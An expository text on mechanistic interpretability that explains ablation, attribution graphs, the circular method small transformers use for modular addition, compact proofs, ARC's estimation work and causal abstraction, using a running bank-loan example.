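Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried the one-at-a-time approach on a very small network that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. When they silenced single neurons, two of the input neurons seemed to matter most. They then cut single connections, and the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself. Yet silencing neuron 0, which also removed this connection, had almost no effect.

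This result makes sense if the connection was inhibiting neuron 0. Removing the connection could then let the neuron disrupt the rest of the network, while silencing the neuron would not. Consistent with this, Fakhar and Hilgetag found that the most important connections were ones through which neurons inhibited themselves or each other. They also found pairs of parts where damaging one impaired play and also damaging the other restored it.

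To allow for such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced many combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, and neuron 0 now ranked first. The Shapley value is a better measure of how much a neuron matters, but it can't distinguish AND from OR, so it can't show what a neuron does either. They had to study the network's workings separately to learn that.

### From information to role

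Hu and colleagues set out the steps that lead from observing something inside a network to explaining how it works. Researchers often begin by training a small program, called a probe, to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. If a probe can predict an applicant's age from activity inside the bank's program, that activity carries information about age, but the bank's program may never use it. Language models can encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the information matters. Hu and colleagues report that, similarly, researchers can work out the category of the object someone is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

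To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can remove or change it and see whether later activity or the output changes as expected. If so, the information is causally relevant, but researchers may still not know its causal role, meaning the operation it performs. For example, the engineer may find that ablating the postcode unit lowers the scores of people in group A. This would happen if the unit detected group A, but also if it estimated house prices and group A had more expensive houses.

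Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a part is supposed to perform and deriving predictions that other accounts would not make. The engineer could test the unit on an applicant from group B who has an expensive house. If the unit estimates house prices, it should respond strongly, and if it detects group A, it should stay at 0. The engineer can also predict that patching the unit should change some quantities, such as the total score, but not others, such as the income unit's output.

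*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives a real example from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can mistake an apple for a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. An attribution method could correctly highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. For those neurons, a written label counts as evidence that the thing is present, so we can expect other labels to cause similar mistakes.

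### When the network compensates

Ablation can mislead researchers about how much a part contributes, because the rest of the network may behave differently once that part is removed. Suppose the bank's program also has a backup unit, which outputs 12 for people in group A whenever the postcode unit outputs nothing. Someone in group A who earns £35,000 normally scores 50. If the engineer ablates the postcode unit, the backup switches on and the score falls only to 47. The postcode unit seems to contribute 3 points, although it was supplying 15.

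Real language models do something similar, which researchers call self-repair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* describes the "Hydra effect", in which later layers change their behaviour in ways that partly compensate for an ablated attention layer. An ablation score therefore measures the damage that remains after self-repair. Hu and colleagues add that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs, so adding a fixed amount to every score can't correct for it.

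The engineer can prevent the repair by holding the backup unit at its usual output of 0 during the ablation. The score then falls by the full 15 points, which is what the unit contributed to the original decision. The 3-point fall is also correct, but it measures the effect of removing the unit while the backup can still compensate. The engineer needs that figure before deleting the unit to stop the program favouring group A, because it shows that the deletion would barely help.

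An intervention can also make a part look more important than it is. When researchers suddenly silenced a brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing immediately got worse, but after permanent damage to the region, their singing recovered. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs circuits further along, so the immediate effect does not show what the region itself contributes to singing.

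### How the parts work together

Someone can know the role of every part without knowing how the parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity on both sides of a region near the front of the brain predicted the coming movement. Each side might have maintained this activity independently, the two might have held redundant copies, or each might have needed the other.

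When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggests that either side could maintain the plan and that an undisturbed side could restore the other. The researchers could not have reached this conclusion by silencing only one side, or by listing the regions whose activity predicted the movement.

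The bank's engineer could use the same approach. If ablating either of two units alone has little effect but ablating both removes the bonus, each unit can probably replace the other. With thousands of units, the engineer could not test every combination and would need some way to guess which ones to test.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for generating such guesses about language models. The first step is to build a replacement model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to read, so the replacement model uses features instead. Most features are inactive at any moment, and many seem to stand for one recognisable thing.

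A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its other main layers, called MLPs, process the information at each token. The replacement model keeps the attention layers and replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. At layer ℓ, the transcoder calculates the activity of its features as

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

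where x(ℓ) is the original model's activity at that layer, E(ℓ) is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. It then estimates the output of the MLP at layer ℓ as

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k),

where the sum covers every layer k up to ℓ, and D(k→ℓ) is another table of learned weights. Training reduces the difference between these estimates and the MLPs' real outputs, with a penalty for having many features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for a typical token.

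In a small research model with 18 layers, the replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time, on prompts where the original was correct but not very confident. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction for the transcoder's errors at every layer. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information passes between each pair of tokens. The corrected version always gives the original model's output for that prompt, but this is not evidence that the features are right, because the corrections make up for whatever the features miss.

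An attribution graph shows how this corrected version reached its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error corrections and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct routes between them. A feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 3 therefore contributes 6 to the next feature. Adding up all the links into a feature gives its input before the threshold.

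Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so the researchers prune it, keeping the nodes and links that most influence the output. They can typically remove nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly supplied "Austin" to finish a sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct route also ran from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested the Texas step in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".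 This is much better evidence about the features' role than an ablation would have been, because merely damaging something necessary could have led to any wrong answer, and the model gave the one expected if the features represented the state.

### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

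The method takes the attention patterns as given, so its graphs can leave out part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature that responds to text following the label "(B)". The graph did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, which is what most people would want to know. The graphs also leave out features that are inactive because others suppress them, even when that inactivity explains the answer.

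The replacement model may also work differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but became much worse over many layers. The graphs are therefore best treated as hypotheses to be tested on the original model.

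Later work has mostly extended the method to other systems. Anthropic released tools for making the graphs in May 2025, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a software library for training cross-layer transcoders at larger scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the graphs to models that process images and text, though human experts still have to derive the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the graphs to image generators and tests whether changing features can override the colours a generator tends to give particular objects. On one generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this worked more often with features chosen from the graph than with features that were simply active together, but the changes still destroyed the object in a third of cases.

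### 36 + 59

Arithmetic makes it unusually easy to check what a feature does, because researchers can try every problem in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. They then traced how the model calculated 36 + 59.

The model added the numbers along separate routes at the same time. On one route, features responded to the approximate sizes of the two numbers and produced a sum of about 92. On another, a feature responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and activated features for sums ending in 5. The model combined these results to get 95.

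When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers traced the answer of 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method. They suggest that it learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until its sums were correct, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. The model's explanation does show that 95 is correct, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached 95.

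The evidence for the traced method comes partly from interventions. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, while the same reasoning would predict 92. The two routes are therefore fairly well established, but the researchers can't yet predict the result of every change to them.

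Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 plus 9 active in text that contains no explicit sums, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. Ablating the feature might have shown that it mattered to the citation, but the specific change in the year's last digit from 5 to 8 supports the claim that the feature adds final digits.

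After looking at examples of text in which this feature was active, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistakenly thought it represented any sum ending in 5. Such a feature would also respond to 7 + 8, and this one did not. They discovered the mistake because they could test every pair of numbers. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so similar mistakes about the features involved in refusals would be harder to find.

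They can also explain why the model needs a step for particular pairs of digits. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, which we can write as f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y). It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature for sums equal to 5 should be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive if the threshold is zero. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature would also respond wrongly to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single step of this kind can therefore detect a sum of 5 in general. The model can avoid the problem by combining features that each detect a narrower set of pairs.

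The rough sum only needs to be less than 5 away from the true answer, because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart. If the estimate is 92, the only number ending in 5 that close to it is 95.

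## Explaining why a mechanism gives its answer

The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 covers only a few of the model's features. Researchers have explained almost the whole computation of a much smaller network, including why it gives the right answers.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This means dividing the ordinary sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The networks trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to add nearly all the others correctly.

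To illustrate their method with p = 7, we place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, so that each step is a seventh of a turn. We add two numbers by adding their angles. For 5 + 4, nine steps take us once around the circle and two steps further, to 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line and so would never wrap around.

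Let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. When k = 1, neighbouring numbers are one step apart on the circle, and when k = 2 they are two steps apart. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. It converts the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these using two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
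3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

For a = 5, b = 4 and k = 1, the cosines of the two angles are −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and, in the same way, a sine of 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of the angle for 2. Step 3 then gives these scores:

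| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

A cosine reaches 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, this happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the remainder we want. The argument covers every pair of numbers, including those the network never saw in training.

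### Why several frequencies help

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are much closer together. When k = 1, the answers on either side of the right one score 0.998. Choosing another frequency only changes which wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. When k = 14, for example, an answer off by 8 is 14 × 8 = 112 steps away on the circle, one step short of a full turn, so it also scores 0.998.

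The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores −0.99 at frequency 35, so its total for frequencies 14 and 35 is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. An answer that is off by 16 totals 1.96 at the same two frequencies. But it scores −0.65 at frequency 52, which reduces its total to 1.30, while the right answer's total rises to 3.

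If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. Small errors in the network's sines and cosines could easily erase a lead of 0.002, but only large errors could erase one of 2.4.

### What a list of frequencies leaves out

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network works this way. A weighted sum of the terms cos(w(a + b − c)) for the five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its scores. They matched 433 of the 512 neurons in its main processing layer to formulas that each used a single frequency. Replacing the activity of all 433 with these formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent.

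The last two experiments alone would have shown that these five frequencies matter, but not how they produce a sum. The particular frequencies are also largely accidental. Four networks trained from other random starting parameters used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the starting parameters determine which frequencies a network adopts. The trigonometric argument explains why all these sets of frequencies work, which makes it a second-level reason in Skow's sense. We can also use it to make predictions that we couldn't make from a list of frequencies alone. For example, a network left with only frequency 14 should struggle to tell apart answers that differ by 8.

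Knowing the method also helped Nanda and colleagues explain a puzzle about training called grokking. The network got its training pairs right early on, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of passes through the data and then rose suddenly. By measuring how much the network relied on the five frequencies, they found that it had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes and then built the circular method gradually over the next 8,000. Accuracy on new pairs rose only after that, as the network lost the memorised answers.

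### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this method the Clock and reports that networks of a similar design often use another method, the Pizza, instead. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that a Clock network has to multiply sines and cosines to get the total angle. A Pizza network adds the two points on the circle, as if laying two arrows end to end. The combined arrow points halfway between the two original arrows, or in the opposite direction, and doubling its angle gives the angle of the sum.

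The length of the combined arrow depends on how far apart the numbers are on the circle. On our circle of seven, 5 and 4 are neighbours, and their combined arrow has length 1.80. But 5 and 1 are nearly opposite, so their arrows almost cancel, leaving a length of 0.45. A single Pizza frequency therefore gives a weak signal for some pairs. This may be why these networks often run several imperfect copies of the method in parallel, since pairs that are opposite at one frequency need not be opposite at another.

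The Clock and the Pizza are easy to confuse, so a good fit to one method's formulas is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each method's formulas account for 81 per cent of the variance in an artificial example of the other. Only the Pizza's scores depend on the difference between the inputs, so a better test measures how much of the variation in the right answer's score remains among pairs with the same difference. Earlier researchers found 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza network. The networks in the 2026 paper had values of at least 0.976, so they resemble Clocks.

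*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a more general one, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 35 leaves 3 when we divide it by 5 and 2 when we divide it by 7, it must be 23. The networks can do something similar even when the modulus is a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors to divide by. In a Pizza network that added modulo 59, neurons with frequency 15 responded to numbers spaced about 59/15, or roughly four, apart. Other groups of neurons had different spacings, and only the right answer fitted them all. The paper found the same pattern in a Clock network.

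The general account explains why both kinds of network get the right answer, but predicting which sums a network is most likely to get wrong still requires knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a network need not follow the formula literally, and this applies to all these accounts. The trigonometric argument proves that an ideal version of the method always works, but we still need some reason to think that the actual network, with its 79 other neurons and its rounding errors, is close enough to the ideal.

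### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how much an explanation of a model contributes to a guarantee about its accuracy. They use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy, then measure the proof's length and how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

We can prove a small model's exact accuracy by running it on every possible input, which takes a lot of computation but no insight. We can also prove, without any work, that its accuracy is at least zero. A good explanation of the model should allow a proof that is much shorter than checking every input but still gives a lower bound close to the true accuracy.

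Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. They work by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, so a 31 gets more than three times as much attention as a 30.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this explanation. These are four of them, with averages over all 151 models:

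| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs only | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the role of size in attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first strategy checks all 16.8 million sequences. The second relies on the network taking a weighted average of what it attends to. Suppose the sequence is 12, 40, 7, 20. If the network correctly answers 40 for every simplified sequence that contains only 40, the final 20 and either 12 or 7, it must also get the full sequence right. Each simplified sequence has at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer to check.

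Because small numbers receive little attention, the third strategy can group all third numbers well below the largest instead of checking each one separately. It assumes that every number in the group interferes with the answer as much as any of them could. This saves work but weakens the guarantee, because the worst case for one part of the network may never occur together with the worst case for another.

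Suppose two parts of a network contribute +5 and −5 for some inputs, and −5 and +5 for others. Their total is always zero, but a proof that treats each part separately has to allow for a total of −10. The refinement in the table reduces this kind of underestimate, and without it the guarantee falls by half.

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but the quality of the explanation also mattered. Among proofs that assumed attention depends only on the size of each number, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks in which that assumption was closer to the truth. Gross and colleagues also found it hard to shorten the parts of the proof about things they did not understand, such as exactly how the network copies a number. They admit that writing the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the networks.

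### Errors without a pattern

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. An explanation usually leaves out many small effects that look like noise. If a hundred of them each raise or lower a score by 0.01 at random, they typically add up to a change of about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all of them going the same way and adding up to 1. When the researchers separately simplified each table of weights behind the attention pattern, they had to allow for errors orders of magnitude larger than the real ones, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

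They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a proof could be long or weak even when the explanation captures everything important, and proof length would be a poor measure of what someone understands about the network. It is an imperfect measure anyway, because a person can grasp "attend to the largest number and copy it" in a few seconds without being able to prove anything about the network's accuracy.

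Conversely, a table of the network's answers to all 16.8 million sequences would prove its exact accuracy but, like a printout of its weights, would not help anyone understand why the answers are right.

### Estimates derived from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work on compact proofs, has since pursued a less strict version of the idea. Its researchers try to estimate a model's accuracy by reasoning from the model's structure, instead of proving that the accuracy is at least some number. This lets them treat small errors as random unless they have reason to think otherwise.

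ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) contrasts its approach to estimation with sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and averaging the outputs. Suppose a program can receive about a million different inputs, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. We try a hundred inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would suggest that the average is close to 1. ARC's estimate would rise only to 0.0001, because we have learned the outputs for a hundred inputs and found no reason why the others should be similar. The sampling estimate is more sensible in practice, but it shows only that there must be a reason for the pattern, and ARC wants estimates that depend on finding that reason.

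Finding the reason a mechanism gives its answer could be especially useful for rare events. If we know that a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, we can multiply the probabilities and get one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would require running the system about 10¹⁸ times.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly the size of the network, that would allow estimates at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC does not expect people to be able to read these explanations, which might be as incomprehensible as the network, so an algorithm would use them. ARC could therefore succeed without anyone understanding the network in Strevens's or Hills's sense.

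The clearest success so far is with networks that have random weights and so have not learned anything. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with the distribution of the inputs and work out the averages, correlations and more complex statistics of each layer's activity in turn, without running the network. With 256 units per layer, the best versions of their method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for those with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

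The method relies on the activity in a random network being close to a bell curve. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, so an algorithm for trained networks would need a way to identify which ones to track. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that the organisation does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. The researcher also says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", the term it uses to distinguish its estimates from sampling.

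### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of tiny trained networks for other researchers to explain. The models in ARC's *AlgZoo* have 8 to 1,408 parameters, and many of them find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but has failed to fully understand one with 432.

The simplest model that the post explains has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand, with two units that read the numbers one after the other. By the end, the first unit holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't, and the second unit holds the reverse. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the units end at 0 and 2, which shows that the second number is smaller. The trained model does almost the same thing but weighs the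 two numbers very slightly differently in some cases. ARC calculated from the size of this mismatch that the model should make about one mistake in 13,000, which is very close to its actual error rate.

ARC also tests whether an explanation is complete, using a method it calls surprise accounting. The method measures, in bits, the coincidences that remain once we have the explanation. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. In the 10-parameter model, the signs and sizes of the parameters account for 14 bits and some further comparisons for 4. Two pairs of numbers also have to match to within one part in about 2,000, which adds 22 bits. ARC considers the explanation complete, and the model fully understood, if the total, here 40 bits, is no more than the amount of selection that training needed to produce the model.

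The 432-parameter model reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 units do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and another tracks how much the most recent number has raised the maximum. Several of the units calculate a maximum that leaves out one position, which is useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. If the numbers are 3, 9 and 7, the maximum is 7 without the 9, and 9 without the 3 or the 7. ARC used this idea to build a larger model by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the remaining 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to units in its own version.

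Readers of the post have made some progress. In a comment that begins *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader described four of the units with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another reader ablated parts of the model, but almost every ablation badly damaged its accuracy, so the ablations could show only that nearly every part matters. The same reader also described how the units jointly represent the position of the answer. Someone replied by asking whether this description could be turned into an estimate of the model's accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in the model's behaviour.

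As of August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described these models as remarkably hard to interpret fully. Large language models can easily do the same tasks, so ARC sees the difficulty as a warning for anyone who hopes to understand them completely.

The warning depends on how much one expects from an explanation. A mechanic can understand an engine without being able to calculate how often it will fail, and the readers' accounts of the 432-parameter model would satisfy many people who asked how it works. ARC's standard better suits someone who needs to know that nothing important is missing. Someone who fully understands 5 of the 16 units still doesn't know whether the other 11 do something dangerous on rare inputs.

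### When there may be no short explanation

Modular addition has a simple mathematical definition, and the network's method follows from a theorem. Critics may object that most of what large models do is not like this. A model might rely on thousands of rough rules that each help with some cases, with no principle that explains why they work together.

The best-known evidence for this comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) looked for the neurons that matter most when language models add, subtract, multiply and divide. It found that many of them respond to particular patterns in the numbers and promote answers that fit those patterns. It concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general procedure. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), these neurons are a small fraction of the total, mostly in the middle and later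 layers. Removing them badly damages a model's arithmetic but has much less effect on many of its other abilities.

Suppose a model uses such a bundle to add 48 and 27. One neuron adds a point to every answer from 70 to 79, another to every odd number, and a third to every multiple of 5. Only 75 gets all three points. This explains why the model gets 48 + 27 right, and we could give a similar explanation for any other sum. But to explain why the model is good at addition in general, we would have to describe every rule and check that, for nearly every sum, the rules that apply single out the right answer.

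One reply is that what looks like a bundle of rules may be a general method that nobody yet understands. A neuron in the modular addition network that responds to every fourth number would look like a rough rule to someone who had not thought of placing the numbers on a circle. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* also lists neurons that affect the answers but fit none of its rules, and suggests that they may belong to the bundle too, responding to patterns we don't yet understand. They might equally belong to a general method that nobody has recognised. Researchers would need more than a list of the rules they have found to show that no such method exists.

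This reply cannot work for every behaviour, though. A network needs a general method only if the task has one, and many tasks probably don't. No theorem determines which borrowers will repay a loan, so a program that predicts repayment may have nothing better to learn than many loose associations.

A bundle of rules can still be easier to describe than the behaviour it produces. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers between 0 and 999, so an accurate account of how a model adds them that used a few thousand rules would be much shorter than a table of answers. By the standard of compact proofs, it would provide some understanding, although much less than the trigonometric argument does. The guarantee might also be weak, because a proof would have to allow for the worst ways the rules could conflict.

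If the bank's program is a bundle of this kind, the engineer may never find a neat reason why a postcode is worth 15 points. The full answer could be several hundred small adjustments, each of which happened to improve predictions for some of the old borrowers. The view that understanding is just knowledge of causes is most convincing here, because once the engineer knew all the adjustments and how they combine, there might be no further principle to find. But the engineer would still have to keep hundreds of adjustments in mind to predict what the program would do with the next applicant.

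## When several explanations fit the same network

Researchers who think they have found a network's method need to check that the network isn't using a different one. This can be hard, since even methods as different as the Clock and the Pizza fit each other's formulas fairly well. The best-known formal test, from the theory of causal abstraction, compares interventions on a proposed algorithm with interventions on the network.

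### Causal abstraction

Suppose the engineer proposes that the bank's program follows the points rule. This rule is an algorithm with two intermediate variables, the income in thousands and the bonus for the postcode. It adds them and approves the applicant if the total is at least 45. The engineer also needs a map from the network's activity to these variables. For example, the map could match the income unit's output to the income and the postcode unit's output to the bonus.

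The rule refuses both a person in group B who earns £35,000 (35 + 0 points) and a person in group A who earns £20,000 (20 + 15 points). If we run the algorithm on the first person but set the bonus to the second person's 15 points, the total is 50 and the algorithm approves. The engineer can do the same to the network by patching the postcode unit's activity from the second person's run into the first's. If the network also approves, the two interventions have matching results.

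The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. In practice, researchers try a sample of swaps like this one and report the proportion that match, called interchange intervention accuracy. The test covers the steps of the algorithm as well as its answers.

A variable doesn't need a unit of its own. Suppose one unit outputs the income plus the bonus, and another outputs the income minus the bonus. The bonus is then half the difference between them. For the person on £35,000 both units output 35, and for the person on £20,000 they output 35 and 5. To give the first person the second person's bonus, the engineer converts the first pair into an income of 35 and a bonus of 0, replaces the bonus with 15, and converts back to get outputs of 50 and 20. Researchers call such a conversion an alignment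 map. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which finds one through training.

### Two algorithms that both pass

XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a network's first layer has two units that copy the inputs, and the rest of the network computes whether they differ. One algorithm for XOR stores both inputs at this layer and compares them later, while another compares them immediately, so the layer holds the result.

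The second algorithm is wrong about this network, but it can still pass the test. The layer has only four possible states, so we can write an alignment map as a table:

| First unit | Second unit | Result of comparison | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both inputs are on, and we swap in a result of 1 from another run. In our table, the row with a result of 1 and a remainder of 1 has only the first unit on. When we put the layer in that state, the network outputs 1, as the second algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, but this doesn't show that the layer compares anything, because our table already contains the comparison.

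### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively and found that several circuits could reproduce one behaviour. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, contained 85 circuits that could each compute XOR alone, as the full network did. The researchers found, on average, about 536 ways to label each circuit's units with logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activity.

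They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units where every swap matched. They found matches for both algorithms, with 159 successful mappings across the two. In total, this small network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of which conflicted.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one successful mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The labelled circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the largest circuits.

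XOR has only four possible inputs, which makes it easy for many explanations to fit equally well. When Méloux and colleagues trained each network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but with no clear further drop beyond four functions. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

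Some of these explanations could be true together. If a network has two routes to an answer and either is enough, a circuit containing only one of them will still produce the answer. An engineer who finds that circuit is wrong only in thinking it is the complete explanation. Two explanations are harder to reconcile when they assign different roles to the same unit.

### Matching any algorithm to almost any network

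The trick with the XOR table works very widely. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs the task, if researchers may use any alignment map they like. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
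3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under the second assumption, a layer's activity identifies the input, so the map can look up the value any variable in the algorithm would have. Under the third, the map can always put the layer in a state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts after a swap. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost certainly satisfy the second assumption if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

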